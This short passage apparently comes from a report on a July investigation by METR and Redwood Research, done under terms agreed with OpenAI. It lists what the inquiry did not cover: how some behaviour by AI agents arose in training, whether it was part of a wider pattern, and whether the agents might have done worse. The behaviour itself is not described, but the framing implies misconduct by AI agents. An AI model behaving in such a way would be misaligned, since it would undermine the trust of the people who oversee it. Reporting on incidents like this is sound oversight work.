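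Under the terms that METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI, the July investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern of incidents, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
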